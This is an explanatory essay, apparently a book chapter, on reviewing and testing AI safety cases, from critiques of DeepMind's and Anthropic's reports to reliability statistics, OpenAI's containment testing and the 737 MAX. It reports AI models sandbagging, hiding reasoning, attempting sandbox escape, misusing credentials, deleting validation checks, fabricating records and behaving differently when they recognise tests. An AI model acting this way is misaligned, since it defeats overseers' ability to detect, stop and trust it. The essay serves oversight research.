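These examples are good evidence against the top-level claim as DeepMind worded it, since that claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody at either company was trying to do damage or hide it. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Still, a scheming model could disguise sabotage as a similar honest mistake, which would take some stealth but perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed.

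The reviewers mention a better example only briefly. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader deliberately concealed unauthorised positions. It is hard to say whether he had "top human-level" stealth, partly because DeepMind never defined the term precisely.

The reviewers also found little support for the premise in DeepMind's paper. A diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the text contained only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled people.

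### How much the tests supported

The reviewers judged how well DeepMind's test results fitted each claim compared with its opposite. They gave their ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming. | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on those tests. | Moderate |
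| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth. | Weak |
| A model that fails the situational awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness. | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails those tests. | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weak |

The two tests described above, removing traces and evading a monitor, provided most of the useful evidence about stealth. A model could fail some of the other stealth tests just because it was bad at planning. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

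The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said that doing so forced them to look at it from several angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. The ratings depend on the reviewers' judgment, so another pair might well have rated some of the weak evidence as moderate.

### The three counter-cases

None of the reviewers' counter-cases argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. Each argues that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

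The first is about the tests. A model might deliberately do badly on them, which is called sandbagging. DeepMind took Gemini's failures on tests as evidence that it lacked situational awareness, but a model aware enough to recognise a test could have failed on purpose. The reviewers add that severe hazards typically call for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by testing a system only from the outside. This may be true, but it would defeat any safety case that relies on such tests of a current AI model, so it is not a reason to think DeepMind's is worse than others.

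The second and most damaging counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind didn't say who would check the model's work, how quickly they would have to act or who could switch it off. An AI system can produce far more than people have time to read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. If oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a model would need less stealth to get past it, so the model's failure on a test of top human-level stealth would not be reassuring.

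The third is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation. Results for one version may not apply after the next update. A model that helps maintain the testing software could interfere with it, and managers could relax oversight to save money. DeepMind could answer much of this by publishing how it controls updates and who has the authority to stop a deployment.

### Limits of the DeepMind review

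The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Its staff clarified the top-level claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. When the reviewers report that a hazard analysis or a description of the system is missing, they therefore mean that DeepMind had not published it. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents instead of reconstructing them.

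It is also doubtful whether DeepMind ever used the case to decide anything. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but in a later version of its safety framework DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, many of their findings describe work still to be done rather than mistakes.

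Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also helped create Assurance 2.0. Some of the review's criticisms, such as its criticism of the either-or argument, are partly complaints that DeepMind did not follow this family of methods. They deserve less weight than the objections about oversight, which would hold under any method.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given its reviewers much better access. Its sabotage risk reports, which resemble safety cases, argue that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, such as corrupting safety research or planting flaws in later models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates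 frontier AI models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted risk report and a draft of the internal review, and asked Anthropic's staff further questions. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that training had not taught the model to hide its reasoning. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. It had managed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

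METR asked Anthropic about training pressure on the model's chain of thought, and Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because Anthropic's argument relied on the model being unable to hide its reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the published report would have had no reason to ask about the pressure.

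METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. For example, a model might learn to act on misaligned goals, or to recognise a test, without writing down the thought. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. The drop is only a rough measure of what Anthropic fixed, because some of the issues in the final version were new.

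### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but raised two major objections. The first was that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. The second was that Anthropic's assessment could have missed other bad behaviour, as suggested by the model's cheating on METR's own tasks. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

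METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of them had at first given more worrying answers and changed them after Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism.

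In May, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. It learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. METR explains in its summary that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR's March review, though careful, had missed the error and also described all five as changing their minds.

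METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found deeper faults in the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so even 16 reassuring answers were compatible with a large risk. Staff also learned from the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher danger level in or out, which METR thought might have encouraged reassuring answers.

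METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. This reasoning is sensible for a model already in use, but nobody deciding whether to release a new model has months of public use to draw on.

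The May review also illustrates how errors may go unnoticed when a review's scope is narrow. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the relevant expertise. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap of about eleven months, ending in April 2026, in its use of filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A specialist who asked for the filters' logs might have found the gap sooner.

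Anthropic's reports also don't automatically receive outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so.

### Who controls what reviewers publish

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March and May reviews but did not. The only redaction was the rewording of one minor issue in March. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

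METR got closer to this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. The public report did not need any company's approval.

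However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes the concessions. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but a reviewer who needs to be invited back has a reason to demand stronger support for criticism than for praise.

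### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and so does not have to rely on documents the company has prepared for a review. METR's pilot report draws on such an exercise at Anthropic, in which an embedded red team looked for weaknesses.

The idea gained support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for greater caution in developing frontier AI. OpenAI then indicated that it would support independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI engaged four outside organisations in November, which will be an early test of how much access it gives in practice.

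Embedded evaluators are in a similar position to a nuclear operator's internal assessors. They can notice that staff have switched off a monitor, or that a test in the safety case never ran. They may also come to like their colleagues and accept the company's view of what is normal. If the company pays them and can end the arrangement at will, they have another reason to soften their criticism. Paying them from a common fund, and appointing them for a fixed term that the company cannot cut short, would reduce this pressure. AI companies could also follow the rule for nuclear safety committees and tell a regulator whenever they reject an evaluator's advice.

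OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed giving each other access to their commercial models for testing. Rai describes the negotiations, first reported by The Information, as unfinished. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults. But it would see only products already on sale, not the internal models or the safety arguments. Engineers at the two companies also use similar methods, so they may miss some of the same faults.

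### Audit laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and whether they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as one that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government the power to verify their claims. The paper reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

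Legally requiring audits would remove some of the weaknesses of voluntary review. A company could not quietly withdraw from review, and an auditor would not depend on the company's goodwill to be allowed back. The law would still have to specify who chooses the auditor, because a company that can choose among competing firms may pick the most lenient.

It may also be hard to find enough auditors who know the field and have no ties to the companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but the people who write, review and regulate safety cases may as a result have learned the subject from one another.

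An audit's scope matters as much as the requirement to have one. If the law requires auditors to check only that a company followed its own published procedures, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees and stop there. METR more usefully asked whether their answers could support the conclusion at all.

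## Testing the claims and the safeguards

If a company claims in its safety case that it can stop a misbehaving model within a minute, an auditor can ask for the evidence. The auditor can also ask the company to stop one, and time it. A test like this can expose a false claim before an accident does. Companies can test how the system behaves, whether its safeguards work when needed, and whether reviewers would notice an error in the safety case.

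### What clean trials show

Suppose an infusion pump delivers the right dose in all of 300 trials. If it really failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The results therefore support "below 1%" with 95% confidence, and nothing much stronger. For a failure probability p and n clean trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A 1% limit would still allow up to 400 wrong doses a day if 10,000 patients each took four doses a day.

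The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If engineers ran 30 scenarios ten times each, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, which would support only a claim of "below 10%". If testers notice only half the failures, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers can't get back to 1% just by fixing the fault and deleting the result, because the repaired pump needs 300 new trials without a failure.

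Failures of AI models can be too rare to show up in a few hundred trials. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude had internet access and found three in which Claude had hacked a real company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a developer running 300 trials would have a 0.6% chance of seeing at least one such incident. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. Anthropic blamed the test setup more than the model, because staff had told Claude it had no internet access when it did. If so, the incidents share a cause, and the rate is even more uncertain than that range suggests.

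Developers can find more failures by making the trials harder. In two tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic set tasks that the model could not finish without leaving its sandbox. The model tried to escape or tamper with the sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 300 runs have a 99% chance of including at least one attempt. However, the 1.5% figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where most tasks give a model no reason to escape.

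### Failure rates too low to test

Designers of airliners aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support that figure. Testing 1,000 computers in parallel would still take 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem.

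They also argued that designers can't avoid this much testing by having separate teams write several versions of the software and putting the outputs to a vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, two will rarely fail together. But the designer has to show that the failures are unrelated, which takes as much testing as the original claim. There is also evidence that failures are often related. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

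*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) supports a similar conclusion by working out what a rational person should believe after a test without failures. Someone who starts with no other information and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Much more confidence than that is justified only if the person already had it before the test.

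That prior confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that part of the software meets its specification, a design simple enough to check completely, or long service by a very similar system. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence with testing would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical software needs.

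Designers can also reduce what they have to demonstrate. If a mechanical limiter on the pump cannot pass more than a tolerable dose per hour, the software no longer has to be almost perfect. The limiter needs its own evidence, but it is simple, and 3,000 trials without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

### Safeguards that sit idle

A shutdown valve on a gas pipeline may stay open for years. If it rusts in place, nobody finds out until an emergency, so process plants carry out proof tests, in which staff deliberately trigger the valve and check that it closes. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate λ per year and staff test every T years. A fault then stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the proportion of time in which the valve would fail to close is roughly

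λT/2

With λ at 0.02 and a test every year, this is 1%. With a test every five years, it is 5%.

Closing the valve completely interrupts production, so plants often move it only part of the way. Suppose this finds 70% of faults, and the other 30% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years:

(0.7 × 0.02 × 1)/2 + (0.3 × 0.02 × 10)/2 = 0.037

The valve would now be unavailable 3.7% of the time, although the maintenance record shows a passed test every year. A safety case based only on that record would overstate the protection almost fourfold.

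A test that only starts a nuclear plant's backup generator and then switches it off will miss most of the failures that would occur in a full day's use. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide et al., 2007) estimates from American operating records that an emergency diesel generator fails to start about once in 220 attempts. After the first hour, a running generator fails at a rate of nearly 0.1% an hour, which adds up to about 2% over a full day.

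A badly designed test can disable the safeguard. At Buncefield, an English fuel depot, petrol overflowed from a tank in December 2005 and exploded. The tank had an independent switch that should have stopped the flow. British regulators explain in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011) that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Staff did not understand what the padlock was for and left the switch effectively inoperable after testing it.

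Engineers test how a system responds to failures by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. They might unplug the pump's glucose sensor, or feed the controller a reading that hasn't changed for an hour, and see whether the alarm sounds. The results cover only the faults they thought to inject, so a team should choose faults from the hazard log and from records of earlier pumps.

Where a safeguard depends on people, companies hold emergency exercises. Unannounced exercises give better evidence, because staff who know the date will prepare by rereading the procedure and cancelling leave. In one set of undercover tests, investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security carried fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). That result is enough to refute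 a claim that screening reliably stops weapons, but 70 attempts would have been too few to establish the claim even if screeners had stopped them all.

### OpenAI's attacks on its own containment

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to test its containment similarly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to have OpenAI's models continuously attack the boundaries of its research systems. OpenAI says that by November, teams of its strongest models were trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

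Continuous attacks suit this kind of system better than an annual test, because the models and the software around them change from week to week. But when an attack by the current model fails, that is only weak evidence that a more capable model would fail too, and an attacker may overlook the same openings as the people who built the boundary. OpenAI had attacked and hardened its research environments by August, and a model still got out in September.

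OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. Layers also make testing harder, because a good monitor can hide a weak sandbox by ending every attack early. Testers should switch off one layer at a time, in an isolated copy of the system, and check whether the remaining layers are enough.

Testers can also look for misbehaviour instead of weak boundaries. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a large amount of computing power to provoke other models into behaving badly. The auditors change the task or the environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that they have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were in the way, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then use each failure as an injected fault to check whether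 its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. The company plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

### The stop that failed on 20 September 2026

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The responses went like this:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detect | The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. |
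| Acknowledge | A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. |
| Stop automatically | The automatic stop failed. |
| Decide | Staff were unsure whether they should stop the run. |
| Stop by hand | Engineers stopped the run about two and a half hours later. |

OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The first assumption was false, but the monitor detected the access fairly quickly. Detection protects people only if someone or something then stops the run, and OpenAI's summary of its assumptions does not mention stopping.

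In August the company had announced that when a highest-priority alert went out, the teams on call should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a requirement to pause immediately if they could not. If the rule applied to this alert, the run went on for about five times as long as it allowed. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that it had expected the run to stop by itself, and that the run's failure to do so caused confusion about whether anyone should have ended it. The people who were supposed to back up the automatic stop may well have assumed that the run was allowed to continue because it hadn't stopped.

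Testing each part alone would probably have missed this. Engineers could have replayed old misbehaviour to the monitor, paged the person on duty and sent a stop command to an idle run. All three tests could have passed without showing whether an alert triggers the stop command, or what a person does when the command has no effect.

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a similar failure in February 1983. Two circuit breakers should have opened automatically to shut down the reactor, but neither did, and an operator shut it down by hand within about half a minute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Power Plant* (1983) records that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier. Nobody noticed the earlier failure because an operator had started a manual shutdown at almost the same moment. A test of an automatic stop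 therefore has to run without anyone triggering the manual one.

OpenAI has since built the central stop, called Control Room. Before a model produces any output for a research job, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, so the stop doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction. The maximum delay of 35 seconds counts only from when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. On 20 September, detection, acknowledgement and indecision took up almost all of the time. If people hesitated as long in another incident, a 35-second stop would hardly shorten it.

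CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often staff have used it. The underlying research process can also keep running after the model loses permission to produce output, so a program the model had already started might continue. The 35-second figure doesn't cover that time.

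An end-to-end test would run from the event until all activity has stopped. For instance, a harmless script in a copy of the training environment could contact a server that the testers own, without the people on duty knowing it was a test. The testers would measure the time from that contact until the job had produced its last output and every program it started had ended. They should repeat this at night and at weekends, and sometimes disable the automatic stop to see how staff respond. If 60 such tests all finished within five minutes, the company could make the modest claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of similar events would take longer than five minutes from contact to the end of all activity.

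### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A company usually learns how good its reviewers are only when something they approved goes wrong. It can find out earlier by planting errors in a copy of the safety case and counting how many each reviewer catches. The results can also show whether two reviewers share blind spots. Airports test screeners this way by inserting fake images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags.

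Medical journals have tested peer reviewers by giving them papers with deliberate errors. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent about 200 reviewers an invented paper with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of them, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave 607 reviewers for another journal papers that each contained nine major errors. The average reviewer found 2.6 in the first paper, and a short training course made little difference.

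Software engineers have run comparable experiments with requirements documents, which resemble safety cases more closely. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili gave 48 graduate students documents with known faults. Students who each had specific questions about one kind of fault found roughly 35% more faults than the others. Students with a general checklist did no better than those with no instructions. Meeting afterwards produced no net gain, because the number of new faults teams found was about the same as the number they forgot. Some later replications found no advantage for the specific questions, so the findings on checklists and meetings may be more useful.

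The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. Suppose a company plants 20 errors in a safety case, and the reviewers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with nine genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the document contained about 9 / 0.6 = 15, and six remain. In practice planted errors tend to be easier to find, because subtle errors are harder to plant. Changing "monthly" to "yearly" in a table is easy, but removing a hazard and every reference to it takes skill. The estimate of six is therefore probably too low.

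Nobody appears to have published a trial in which professional reviewers searched a full safety case for planted errors. Greenwell and colleagues compared two readers of real cases, but nobody knows how many faults those cases contained, so we can't say whether a typical nuclear or AI reviewer catches 30% of serious errors or 90%. A trial would take a few weeks of reviewers' time. Someone outside the review would need to keep a sealed list of the planted errors and make sure no altered copy reached the people running the plant.

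### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three works for a pump because a pump behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently when tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against scheming. Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

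The measured improvement is about thirtyfold, but the training also led the models to mention more often that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* explains that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility when it published the figures.

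A later OpenAI study found an effect in the opposite direction. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026):

| Measure | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| How often the models said they were being tested | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
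| How often they respected the warnings | 10.2–37.4 percentage points less often than in real use | More often, for all six models |

The likely reason is that many models guessed wrong about what the test measured. Those that realised it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately and studied only six models. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a developer can use the test to compare models even if the scores don't show how often each model will fail.

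In the two studies, recognising a test made models look safer in some cases and less safe in others, depending on the test and on how the model interpreted its purpose. A developer therefore cannot correct for the effect simply by assuming that the true failure rate is somewhat higher than the measured one.

Test recognition also reduces the number of useful trials. Suppose a developer runs 300 trials without a failure, but in 83.7% of them, the highest rate in the study, the model writes that it is being tested. Only about 49 trials are then evidence of how it behaves when it believes the work is real, and those support a claim that the failure rate is below 6%, rather than below 1%. Even this is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

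The problem has grown with each generation of models. Better models notice when simulated tools give inconsistent replies or when an obstacle looks designed to provoke them, so a model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not. OpenAI found this even in simulations that start from real conversations. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, and better evasion of chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A model that can hide its reasoning from a monitor may also hide that it has recognised a test, so a fall in the measured recognition rate would be hard to interpret.

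Developers should at least publish how often the model recognised the test beside each result, and regularly compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Recognition matters less in some tests. A model told to attack a sandbox already knows it is being tested, so the main worry is that it might not try its hardest. A timed test of the stop mechanism can replace the model with a simple script that cannot recognise a test. Developers should still keep the date from the people on duty, who could otherwise recognise the test themselves.

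## Monitoring assumptions and changes after approval

A successful test of a pump's alarm or an AI company's stop mechanism is evidence about the version tested. A month later, an engineer may have updated the software, or a hospital may have started sending patients home with a pump meant for the ward. Changes like these can make a safety case false even if it was sound when a manager signed it and nobody has edited it since. The case may also have relied on a guess that was wrong from the start, such as that nurses answer an alarm within a minute.

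### The automatic trim function of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The failure was in the certification safety assessment, which Boeing used to show the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the aircraft's systems met the agency's rules. Its hazard ratings depended on assumptions about the design and the pilots, much as the claims in a safety case do, though the assessment was not itself a safety case.

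The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. Boeing countered this with MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use the same stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means balancing it so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

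Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016 it decided to use MCAS at low speeds too, where the same effect takes more movement, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down in all, so two uncorrected activations were now enough to take it to the end of its travel, instead of the seven needed under the original design.

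The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after this change and that the ratings stayed the same. The re-evaluation was probably incomplete, because the simulator tests of an unintended activation appear to have stopped at 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and decided that several would be no worse than one, since the pilots would correct each as it came.

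Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Only the two higher ratings required a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree. Either analysis could have drawn attention to the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

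The FAA later set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), in which specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how it had certified the aircraft. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing never updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension. Boeing had written many of the documents as revisions of those for the previous 737, which left the description of MCAS scattered among them. Some FAA staff had been briefed on MCAS, but in disconnected groups. JATR thought that specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded more analysis, and that this would have exposed the danger of the stabiliser overpowering the pilots' controls.

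The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process, so an audit that checked only whether the process was followed would have found nothing wrong.

### Four seconds to respond

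Boeing also assumed that pilots would promptly recognise an unintended activation and correct it. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before reacting to a fault, typically one second for recognition and three for reaction. According to JATR, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test flights into a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

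0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

JATR found no studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second reaction time appears in 1968 guidance on autopilots, which crews of that period watched constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and what to do about it.

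In the Indonesian crash, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing had assumed. But pulling back doesn't return the stabiliser to its old position, and MCAS continued for ten seconds. When the pilots corrected the trim with their switches, they reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later. It activated again more than 20 times in the last six minutes. Another crew, who had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to use the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor.

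The simulator tests could not have revealed this confusion. The NTSB explains that Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the accident flights, the same sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one in the simulator. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

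JATR also criticised Boeing for using a figure in a safety calculation that, in JATR's view, was meant for choosing test flights. Boeing rated the failure "hazardous" outside normal flight, so its probability had to be below one in ten million. Boeing used the figure, one in 1,000, as the probability that the aircraft would be flying in such conditions. The failure itself then only had to be rarer than about one in 10,000.

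Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to recognise the fault and to use the cut-off switches. The order still relied on pilots to save the aircraft, although the first crew had just failed to do so. In the second crash, in Ethiopia, the crew apparently did use the switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was switched back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after this crash. When events contradict an assumption this important, it is safer to stop relying on it until someone has tested it than to remind people to behave as the assumption requires.

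### Controlling a change

A company can prevent much of this by requiring an engineer to trace the effects of each change before it is made. The engineer lists the claims that depend on what is changing, checks whether each would still be true, and records the answer where reviewers will see it. For MCAS, the list would have included the claim that a pilot could hold the nose up with the column alone and the decision that one sensor was enough. Both were easier to defend under the original design, which let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

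A reassessment after a change can also easily be too narrow. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must reassess the changed parts and the areas they affect, but not the rest. JATR found that this worked well enough for separate, well-defined changes but badly for changes that accumulate or interact. The 737 had been accumulating changes since its original certification in 1967. JATR recommended judging each change by its effect on the whole aircraft, including the people who fly and maintain it, and putting more effort into changes that matter more. The Department of Transportation OIG also recommended that the FAA update the rule, and its audit summary lists that recommendation as still open.

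### Safety performance indicators

Change control covers only changes that somebody announces, so it can miss a seal hardening or nurses growing used to an alarm. To catch such changes, a company can use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, chosen so that crossing the threshold shows that a claim in the safety case is false or in doubt. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, makes these indicators part of the safety case.

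To make one, the author takes a claim, finds a measurement that could contradict it, sets the threshold before collecting the data, and names the response. The thresholds in these examples are invented:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors work on 95% of demands. | Successes in 100 checks | 89 or fewer | Reopen the claim, stop welding near gas and issue portable detectors. |
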